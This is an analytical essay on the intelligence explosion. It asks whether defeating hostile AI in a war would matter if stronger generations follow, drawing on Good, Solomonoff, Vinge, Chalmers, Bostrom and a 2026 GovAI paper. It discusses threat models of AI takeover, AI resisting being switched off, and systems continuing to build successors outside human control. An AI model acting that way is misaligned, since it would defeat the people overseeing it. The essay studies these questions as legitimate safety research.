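# The intelligence explosion and the claim that winning a war against AI would settle nothing

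## What the argument says and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones.

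The second step of the argument applies this idea to war and concludes that winning a war against AI would settle nothing. If people defeat hostile AI systems but a stronger generation can follow within months, they have beaten only the weakest opponent they will ever face, and the next will arrive before they can prepare.

"War" and "victory" need fixed meanings here, because loose ones would decide the question in advance. War means any open conflict in which people try to shut down or destroy hostile AI systems. The Palladium essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* uses the word in much this way, for the fight it might take to switch off a program smarter than its owners. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, counts only large-scale, violent and sustained conflicts. Under the looser definition, a few days of purely digital fighting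 would qualify. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential*, that suggests how this might look. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

Victory here means defeating the AI systems that exist at the time, not getting rid of whatever produced them. If it included both, the claim that victory settles nothing would be false by definition.

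### How developers make one generation and use it to build the next

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic makes an AI model by *training* it. Engineers set up a program with billions of adjustable numbers and feed it huge amounts of text and other data, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to what the engineers want. In further rounds, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the procedure reinforces whatever worked. Training takes weeks or months on a great many specialised chips and produces a file of numbers.

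Anyone who holds a model's file can copy it and run many copies at once. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the machines that trained it can then run it in large numbers. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, and each chip can run ten copies at once. The company can then run a million copies on the day training ends. The question-and-answer entry *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* estimates several million copies for a system of human-level generality, based on the 2023 ratio of training to running compute.

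*Compute* is the hardware and processing that developers use for experiments, training and running finished models. A chip in use for one of these is unavailable for the others. The second ingredient is software in a broad sense, including training methods, data and ways of using a finished model. The *software level*, S, is how much AI capability a fixed amount of compute produces. If researchers find a method that reaches last year's performance with half the compute, S has doubled, as measured at that performance.

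A *generation* is an AI system, or a family of systems, that is clearly more capable than the one before it and that developers built after that one or with its help. Developers make each new generation by using more compute, raising S, or usually both. A generation's *successor* is the one that follows it.

AI developers already routinely use existing AI systems to help build new ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, list writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data among the tasks AI does for AI researchers. They also consider later systems that might run the whole cycle, from the research question to the tested result. *AI R&D automation* is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do in place of people. Companies report that this share has risen quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI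 R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI R&D in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a dispute over whether this is the beginning of Good's loop. Some observers see the early stage of a feedback loop, while others see tools inside a human workflow, comparable to programming languages replacing machine code. The two views differ over what sets the pace of research. A programming language makes a programmer faster, but the number of programmers and their working hours still limit the work. The loop closes only when AI systems do so much of the research that the pace depends instead on how good the systems are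 or how many copies are running.

### The five premises

The whole argument needs five claims:

- **Design.** Some AI system can design better AI than people can.
- **Compounding.** Each generation improves the next by enough, and soon enough, that progress speeds up.
- **Willingness.** The systems, or the people who direct them, go on building successors.
- **Response gap.** Human defences and institutions do not speed up to match.
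- **Persistence.** Defeating one generation leaves the means of making the next.

The premises Design, Compounding and Willingness together imply an intelligence explosion. Response gap and Persistence add the claim that winning a war against AI would settle nothing. Removing each premise in turn is the quickest way to see what it contributes to the argument.

Take away **Design** and AI still improves, since people were improving it before AI could help. But new generations arrive at the pace of human research, and a hostile system has no way to get a stronger successor except through people. The premise asks for less than one might think. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, whereas Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay from 2024, needs only the automation of AI research. Nor must any single system outthink the best human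 researchers. By GovAI's count only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and copies running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions. (Whether millions of workers sharing a fixed stock of chips for their experiments would get proportionately more done is another matter.)

Without **Compounding**, AI systems still design their successors, but the gains shrink or the intervals between generations lengthen, and there is no intelligence explosion. Economists express the condition using a single number, the returns to research effort r, which must be above 1. If the condition fails, a hostile generation could still do terrible damage, and the next could still be stronger. But the winners of a war would have longer to get ready, so "before they can prepare" would no longer be a safe assumption.

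**Willingness** is the assumption that either AI systems or the people directing them will choose to build more capable successors. It is harder to refute than it looks, because both would have to decline. An AI system might refuse to build a successor whose goals could differ from its own, for much the same reason that people hesitate to build one, but a company or government could direct other systems to do the work. If every company and government stopped, a system acting on its own might still continue. Several of GovAI's recommendations, including a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and international agreements to pace progress, address the choices of companies and governments.

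If the explosion happens but **Response gap** is false, AI progress speeds up and so do cyber defence, law and military readiness, presumably because people use AI for those as well. Each generation of hostile AI then faces an opponent that has improved as fast as it has. But GovAI thinks AI-enabled pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure could arrive much faster than society can adapt. Institutions might lag partly because they would not know the systems were coming. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view.

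A much stronger form of the premise appears in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement claims that efforts to secure the world's computer networks and DNA-synthesis laboratories would almost surely fail, because a superintelligence (an AI far beyond any human mind) would find another route, such as founding a religion or buying robots to build a secret laboratory. Some of this is asserted without support, but the supplement does give an argument for why people cannot simply rely on AI for their defence: an AI smart enough to close every gap in the internet would itself be dangerous.

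But the strong form fits the war argument badly. The war argument requires a first opponent that people can defeat, followed by one they cannot defeat, or cannot defeat in time. If people cannot beat a superintelligence at all, they never win the first victory that the argument calls empty. Similarly, Goldstein limits his own analysis to systems of roughly human-level power, because a vastly more powerful side would have no use for a theory of strategy.

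**Persistence** is the assumption that the means of making the next generation of AI would survive the war. The explosion doesn't depend on it, and it matters only once the fighting is over. Those means include chips and the factories that make them, published methods, saved model files and people who know how to use them all. It is hard to destroy all of these together. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands in the semiconductor supply chain alone. Knowledge spreads even more easily than hardware. Bengio writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that once a recipe for a rogue AI is generally accessible, it takes only one or a few genocidal people to build one.

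The premise could be false, in which case the second step of the argument would fail even though the first might be right. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which humanity survives by banning research towards extremely powerful AI. They suggest using AI accidents to win support for the ban, and a war would be a very large accident. The obstacle they identify is that the whole world would have to agree to the ban, even though each party stands to gain from advanced AI.

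Even without an intelligence explosion, a war against AI could happen again after people won it if the chips and the knowledge of how to build such AI survived. How soon would depend on how quickly people could rebuild it.

### What an intelligence explosion is not

An intelligence explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise, so steady exponential progress is not an explosion, even when it is very fast. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that cognitive labour from AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. At twentyfold, it would grow by a factor of 400 in two years. If it grew twentyfold again in the third year, growth would still be exponential and the rate would not have changed.

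Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. At one generation a year, four generations take four years. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, four generations take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months, and mathematically any number of generations fits within 24 months. No physical process could keep halving the time forever, but a few generations at this pace would be enough to matter.

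How much acceleration counts as an explosion is partly a matter of convention. GovAI defines it as years of AI progress happening in months or less. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked machine learning researchers about a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely. GovAI's threshold is for AI progress, while the survey's is for technological progress generally, so an explosion in AI software that took years to reach factories and hospitals could meet only GovAI's definition.

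People also confuse the explosion with a single system rewriting its own code. The loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round better, is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, which encourages the mistake. A present-day model that writes better training code does not become more capable by doing so. The code goes into training the next model, which is a different file and may have different goals. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who describes a system that rewrites its code indefinitely and objects that safety would need a guarantee for every new iteration. His objection applies at least as well to a line of separate successors.

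AI takeover is also a distinct event, and it could happen without an intelligence explosion. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, without superintelligence. AI progress could also explode while the systems keep doing what their owners ask. Some group of people would then hold the decisive military advantage that *Situational Awareness* expects from superintelligence, which would be alarming for everyone else but would not be a war against AI.

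### The war version and its nearest relatives

Nobody seems to have published the full argument that winning a war against AI would settle nothing. It is a reconstruction from parts, and the closest published text is Goldstein's. He treats conflict as a repeated choice between fighting and bargaining, and argues that the AI side's chance of winning tends to rise each round as AI improves. In his simplest case there are two rounds, and whoever wins a war in the first also gets the benefits in the second. This gives humanity, the declining side, a reason to attack early.

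In the war version of the argument, AI's chances of winning still rise over time, but a human victory doesn't last. Suppose people have a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 20% chance later. If the first win is final, attacking now gives them a 60% chance of lasting success. If a stronger generation of AI returns for a second war, they have to win both, and their chance falls to 12% (0.6 × 0.2, treating the wars as independent). So if a human victory wouldn't last, the case for a preventive war is much weaker.

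In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make another related argument, this one about safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk a few feet off the ground. The chalk only gets her higher, so the fall is worse. Similarly, they argue, if AI is bound to fail at some point and keeps growing more powerful, a measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse. The war version sounds similar, with victories in place of chalk, because after each victory the next crisis comes when AI is more powerful.

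The comparison with the climber is imperfect, because a war that people win is already a fall, and one they survived. An early fall is better for the climber than a later one, and Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that people may learn from a serious failure how to prevent the next. The war version of the argument therefore assumes that the winners learn too little from the war, or learn too slowly, to change what comes next.

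## From Good's 1965 paper to the warnings of 2026

I. J. Good spent the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, where he worked with Alan Turing and some of the first electronic computers. By 1959 he was writing a report for IBM on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. In it he already described a machine good enough to design a better one, and an "explosion" that would follow. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Good's view that this might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

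Six years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the version people still quote. Most of the paper is about how a brain might store and recall meaning, and the section on ultraintelligent machines fills only about four of its 58 pages. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would be left far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

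The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition that the machine be docile. They also leave out the paper's opening line, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

The proviso is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. People could trust those instructions only if the machine were already honest and willing to help, and then they would already have most of what they wanted from control. The proviso also covers only the first machine. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use. Docility would therefore have to survive every redesign, and he gave no reason to think it would.

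Good later became much gloomier. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note for an award ceremony. Nobody read it aloud, but Barrat later got a copy from Good's assistant. Writing about himself in the third person, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening line of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent a machine takeover, because people would go on building knowing that their rivals would. His pessimism was about people, and the note has no new argument about machines designing machines.

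Good's earlier hopes had been very different. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wanted a single machine under United Nations control. He presumed that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

### One machine against a whole profession

Good compared his machine with any one person, but thousands of researchers build AI systems together, using one another's results. Suppose a machine slightly better than the best of them joins a field of 5,000. The field gains the equivalent of one excellent researcher, and the next generation of AI arrives at about the same time as it would have anyway. Good did write that the machine would "far surpass" any person, which weakens this objection, but he didn't say how far would be enough.

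His argument also leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how soon it would arrive. A machine that took twenty years to design a successor 1% better than itself would satisfy the claim that it could design a better machine, but it would not cause an intelligence explosion. Good argued for the Design premise but only asserted the Compounding premise, with the word "unquestionably".

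Good had some reasons for expecting large steps. In 1962 he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they could probably match a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would get them to a baby Newton or beyond. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. In the 1965 paper he guessed that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, an ultraintelligent one might cost only twice as much. Biology gives this some support, since Newton's brain was not much bigger than other people's. But that is evidence about the cost of hardware, and finding the right design could still be hard at every step.

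Good also considered how an intelligence explosion might fail. A brain with too many neurons might run into problems of organisation, much as companies and countries can grow too large. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He used "explosive" to mean scientific progress far faster than any before, which is a weaker claim than saying that progress would keep accelerating.

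The step from one machine to a whole profession is easier to defend than claims about the size and timing of the gains, and the best defense is that machines can be copied. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal and the next one very little, because memory can pass quickly from machine to machine. Each human expert, by contrast, takes decades to educate. So once one machine can do a researcher's job, the size of the machine workforce depends mainly on how much hardware is available.

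Speed also helps, but less than comparing computer parts with neurons suggests. Good thought the parts might switch a million times as fast, though he also expected an ultraintelligent machine to need an enormous number of them working at once. Faster parts therefore don't speed up the machine's thinking by the same factor. Even a machine that thinks quickly may have to wait for an experiment to finish.

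The remaining reply is that machines may work together better than people do. Good compared them with human committees, whose members have to communicate by speech, which is slow. He wrote that if the machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or several. Solomonoff added in an afterthought that a machine with n times the processing capacity should be much more than n times as productive, because all its parts would have rapid access to each other.

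This is more doubtful. GovAI notes that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work, that the most valuable research may be hard to split up, and that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Identical copies might be worse in one respect, because they would presumably share blind spots.

### Solomonoff's shrinking intervals

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, distinguished three stages that Good's definition had combined. The first is a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. The second is a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and the third is one with many times that capacity. He thought it would take about ten years to get from one human-level machine to ten thousand, which would match the whole community.

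He then wrote down a loop. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff used two equations:

- dc/dt = R·x
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first means that the community grows as fast as the money buys new machine researchers. The second means that computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. He set A at 0.1733 so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, about the pace he saw in 1985. Once the machines match the human community, c is 2 and the doubling takes two years, and at c = 4 it takes one year. Each doubling makes further machine researchers cheaper, which shortens the next doubling.

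Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because c is squared, the community grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a definite date. If R is 1, a year of spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the entire human community, and the community reaches infinity in between four and five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the improvement in x.

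Solomonoff did not expect a literal infinity, because he wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid nearby. He claimed more modestly that in the 11-year case the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold. That growth depended on computing costs continuing to fall, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

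The bigger weakness is in the second equation. Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers always produce twice the rate of improvement, however much they have already discovered. But GovAI cites evidence that a steady rate of progress has required substantially more research labour over time in several fields. These include computer hardware, so the equation looks wrong for the technology it describes. The loop could still accelerate, but its acceleration depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the workforce grows.

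Solomonoff also asked how a scientific community a hundred times larger would affect everyone else. He listed the work of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aircraft, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine all of it arriving in a single year. He thought people had used nuclear energy badly even after decades to think about it. He proposed that the machines explain each new technology and predict the results of social decisions, and that people refuse to use anything they couldn't understand. This is a reasonable answer to the Response gap if people have time to listen to the explanations and every competitor accepts the same restraint.

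### Losing foresight, and losing the off switch

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, focused more on what people could foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

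Vinge called the event the "singularity", after the point where a mathematical model stops giving usable answers. He explained in another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, that John von Neumann had already used the word in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased. Von Neumann was apparently talking about ordinary technological progress, whereas Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was essential. Science fiction writers had already found that they could not write convincingly about a future shaped by minds greater than their own, and Vinge expected people in other creative work to run into the same problem.

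Vinge accepted Good's argument but did not share his hope that the machine would be docile. He argued that a machine like the one Good described would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thought bans would fail because every advance in automation gives a competitive advantage, so banning one would just let somebody else get it first.

This loss of foresight is a reason to doubt that the winners of a war against AI would know what to prepare for. Soldiers normally learn from the last enemy, but those lessons might be useless against a generation of AI that reasons in ways nobody can anticipate. People don't need to predict an opponent's every move, though, because cutting the power to a data centre stops any program running there, however clever it is. But somebody has to know which data centres matter and decide to cut the power in time.

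Vinge made another prediction that supports the case for a sudden change. He expected developers to make many false starts on the software for a human-level machine, so that by the time anyone succeeded, the available hardware would be substantially more powerful than the human brain. If so, the owners could almost immediately run the first successful program very fast, or run many copies of it. Today's AI companies are in a similar position because the chips they use to train a model are then free to run it.

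Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in his 1997 book *March of the Machines* that people dominate the Earth because of their intelligence. He warned that machines could become more intelligent than people in the fairly near future and would then dominate instead. Once people had switched on the first powerful machine of roughly human intelligence, they would probably not get the chance to switch it off.

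Warwick assumes that greater intelligence is enough to gain power. But human dominance also depends on numbers, hands, tools and institutions, and a program would have to get the use of such things somehow. Even a machine smarter than any one of its operators might lose to all of them together. Warwick's claim also fits badly with the idea that winning a war against AI would settle nothing, since people who can never stop the first powerful machine wouldn't win even one war.

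### Premises and timescales

David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful philosophical form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote AI for human-level artificial intelligence and AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ meant a system at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will create AI before long, absent defeaters.
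2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers based the second premise on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to have a child ten times as clever. Programming and machine learning seem extendible because people can change a program or train it further.

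The third premise is Good's step. Chalmers supported it with a *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After eight 10% steps, intelligence has slightly more than doubled. A lot depends on the thesis, because if the gain instead halves each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

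Chalmers defended it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differ fairly little on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important. This shows that a small difference in ability can have a large effect on what someone designs. It's weaker evidence that the pattern would continue for hundreds of generations, each starting after its predecessors had found the easier improvements. Turing also had a century of mathematics to work from, and an average person with the same education would have done somewhat better.

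Chalmers knew that "intelligence" may not be a single quantity measurable in percentages, so he offered a version of the argument that doesn't require it to be one. This version needs only a self-amplifying capacity and other important abilities that rise with it. A capacity is self-amplifying if systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate today. A new generation of AI systems could then be much better at AI research but only slightly better at, say, commanding an army, and the danger of the explosion would depend on how much the second ability rose with the first.

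He sorted the things that could block the argument by where they act:

- **Structural obstacles.** The space of possible minds may have limits, the process may never take off, or returns may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The capacity that amplifies itself may not bring the other abilities with it.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** Systems that could create better successors may not do so. They may lack the motivation, someone may actively prevent them, or a disaster or a shortage of resources may intervene.

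He called only the last group defeaters. He thought the main obstacles were likely to involve motivation rather than capacity, which makes Willingness more important than Good's 1965 paragraph suggests. A war could itself be a defeater, either because it was a disaster or because it persuaded the winners to prevent further development.

By "soon after" Chalmers meant within decades, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. His proportionality thesis is about the size of each gain, not how long it takes. At ten years per generation, the eight steps to a doubling would take eighty years. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still think the winners of a war would have plenty of time to prepare for the next one.

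In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, and asked how fast superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he called this transition the *takeoff*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff the least likely of the three. He expressed the rate of takeoff as the effort applied to improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it.

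Whether people could win a war against AI depends heavily on these timescales. Governments have time to negotiate and rebuild in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people may have no time to fight, and the first generation of AI they notice may already be too strong. Repeated wars fit best with a moderate takeoff, where a generation lasts long enough for people to defeat it and its successor arrives before they have recovered.

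Bostrom also described a *crossover*, the point after which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work. He allowed superintelligence to be collective, made up of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now, although the crossover still sounds like one machine improving itself. In 1998 he had said that the scientific community did not count as a superintelligence because it wasn't an intellect. The broader account fits the machines that companies now build, which they can copy in large numbers long before any one copy is a genius.

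### From a machine to a workforce

The September 2026 paper from GovAI centres the argument on the workforce. Besides Hinton and Bengio, its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their involvement shows that the idea has moved well beyond science fiction and philosophy, but it isn't independent evidence that the idea is right. Clark, for example, also co-wrote the Anthropic report that the paper cites for the share of company code written by AI. People inside the companies do, however, have information that outsiders lack.

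As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. The new systems may be more capable, or they may be equally capable but need less computing power, which lets a company run more copies on the same chips. No single copy has to understand the whole of its successor.

This is close to Solomonoff's loop, but his relied on cheaper hardware, which now depends on manufacturing and construction that can take years. GovAI concentrates on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Past technologies have also had feedback loops (better chips run better tools for designing chips), but people still did much of the work in each round, and this time AI would do more of it.

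AI language models produce text in small units called tokens, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and GovAI treats such a run as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives an estimated workforce of 20 million researchers. A margin of a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

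The division assumes that a system with expert research ability would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also uses all of the company's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. And tokens measure how much text the systems produce, not how useful it is, so a million machine researchers might do less useful work than a million human ones. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the machine workforce would probably still be larger than the human one, since leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

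GovAI then considers how fast such a workforce could grow. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a workforce on a fixed budget would grow a hundredfold in eight months to a little over two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But part of the fall in price came from better hardware, so the same growth would take longer with software improvements alone.

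The authors argue that a larger workforce would matter by asking what would happen if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. They answer that progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that ten times more researchers would speed up progress by as much. A restaurant with ten cooks would serve far fewer meals if it lost nine of them, but hiring ninety more wouldn't increase its output tenfold, because it would still have the same stoves.

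The paper lists four frictions of this kind. New ideas get harder to find, experiments and training need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes simply take time. According to the paper, the evidence suggests that an explosion could overcome these frictions, but that evidence is preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect. On ideas getting harder to find, the paper cites estimates that mostly favour acceleration but are highly uncertain. The evidence on compute points both ways. The paper has no data on which tasks would stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much the time-consuming processes would delay progress.

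They also update Solomonoff's warning. Economists have tested the underlying models on growth of a few percent a year, and in the limit the models imply infinite progress in finite time. Real research can't do that, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. An explosion would have to slow down eventually, and nobody knows how far AI would have advanced by then.

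The move to a workforce also changes what people would have to defeat. Good described a single machine that would be both the opponent and the designer of its successor. In a company with millions of AI researchers, the copies that fight people may not be the ones that build the successor. People could shut down every hostile copy and leave the research running, perhaps without realising that it was part of the problem. But a workforce this large needs a great many chips, which are easier to find than a single clever program.

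GovAI concludes that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. At that threshold, AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. GovAI treats crossing it as necessary for an explosion driven by software. It may not be sufficient, since progress could accelerate on its own but too gradually to fit years of advances into months.

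## Whether intelligence is the kind of thing that can raise itself

Looking for GovAI's threshold makes sense only if skill at AI research can feed back into itself. Several critics deny that it can, or think the word "intelligence" obscures where the feedback loop breaks. If they are right, the argument for an intelligence explosion fails even with better measurements.

An old doubt is that makers are more complicated than the things they make. A lathe makes screws, for example, not better lathes. John von Neumann worked on this problem in the late 1940s, because living things do produce descendants more complex than themselves. He concluded, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while each machine above it can build others with greater abilities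 than its own, and the process can become "explosive".

Zhang and colleagues suspect that present language models are below a threshold of this kind. They argue that a system needs an adequate description of its own workings to keep improving itself without help, and that existing models have only partial access to theirs. They also cite experiments in which a model that criticises and revises its own answers stops improving after a few rounds. This is a reasonable account of a single model working only from its own output. These limits are much less of an obstacle to a company whose AI systems write the training code for a separate successor. Those systems can read the code, run the new model and test it without fully understanding their own workings, much as people built language models without being able to inspect their own neurons.

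### Better at what?

A machine can improve enormously at one intellectual task without improving at another. Vinding points out in *When Machines Improve Machines* that computers have been far better than people at nearly all mathematical calculation for many years. Nobody expected pocket calculators to design better calculators. So a new AI system may be "more intelligent" in some sense but no better at designing AI.

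The usual reply, which Chalmers made room for, is that the loop needs only skill at AI research. This is correct, but it narrows a general claim about minds to a claim about one profession, and someone then has to show that gains in AI research lead to further gains.

In programming, a system that gets better at its task sometimes also gets better at improving itself. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which writes variants of its own code, tests them and keeps the ones that work. A better programmer also makes better changes to itself. Outside programming, the system scored close to zero unless people adjusted it by hand, because an agent that gets better at judging scientific papers doesn't get better at rewriting its own code. Researchers at Meta and several universities then let the system also rewrite the part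 that does the rewriting. The new version improved at judging papers and at designing rewards for a simulated robot, which suggests that engineers can sometimes make self-improvement work in areas where skill at the task doesn't help a system rewrite itself, though people still chose the tasks and the scoring.

The objection does little to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. It weakens the war argument more, because that argument also depends on the successor being better at fighting. AI research and fighting overlap in digital conflict, where someone who can write and debug complicated software already has much of the skill needed to break into it. Running a supply line or holding territory has much less to do with AI research.

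### What a doubled score doubles

Chalmers's 10% steps make sense only if intelligence has a scale on which percentages mean something. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this problem to temperature. Going from 1°C to 2°C does not make something twice as hot, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Test scores do have a true zero, so 20% is double 10%, but people care about the ability behind the score.

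Suppose a model's accuracy at predicting which papers a conference will accept doubles from 35% to 70%. If the conference accepts half the papers, a coin flip would score 50%, so the old model was worse than chance, while the new one is useful to an editor. But if the new model writes training code only as well as the old one, the next round of AI research starts from the same place.

Now suppose the test is to write working training code, and a program checks each attempt. If failures are random, the old model needed about 2.9 attempts for each success and the new one needs about 1.4. The same chips now produce twice as much working code, which feeds back into research. If instead the old model always solved the same 35% of the tasks and never solved the others, the new model can do a wider range of work but is no faster at the work the old one could already do.

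A tiny gain in score can also matter more than a doubling. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step project without an error about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that rises to about 90%.

Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating depends partly on the scale used to measure it, because acceleration is a change in the slope of a curve, and stretching part of the scale can create or remove that change. A common choice of scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. *General capability* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports on a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models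 were improving at about twice their earlier pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks.

Measuring in hours only partly solves the problem. METR also estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to over twenty. A model that can handle tasks twice as long does not necessarily double a research team's output.

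The software level S avoids much of this trouble because it measures the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance, and everyone can agree on what it means to need half as many chips. An economist can therefore ask whether each saving in compute leads to the next one sooner, without deciding how intelligent any system is. But S does not measure how dangerous the more efficient system would be in a war.

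### Chollet's brain in a jar

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras programming library, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a false picture of a mind as a "brain in jar" that can become more and more intelligent whatever its surroundings.

Chollet argued that every mind specialises in the problems of its environment and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions, so a gifted child born 10,000 years ago had little chance to use the gift. No single person could build a superhuman AI, and if one appears, civilisation as a whole will have built it. He concluded that a single AI would be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. It would add its work to that of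 a civilisation that had been improving its own tools for millennia, at what he called a roughly linear pace.

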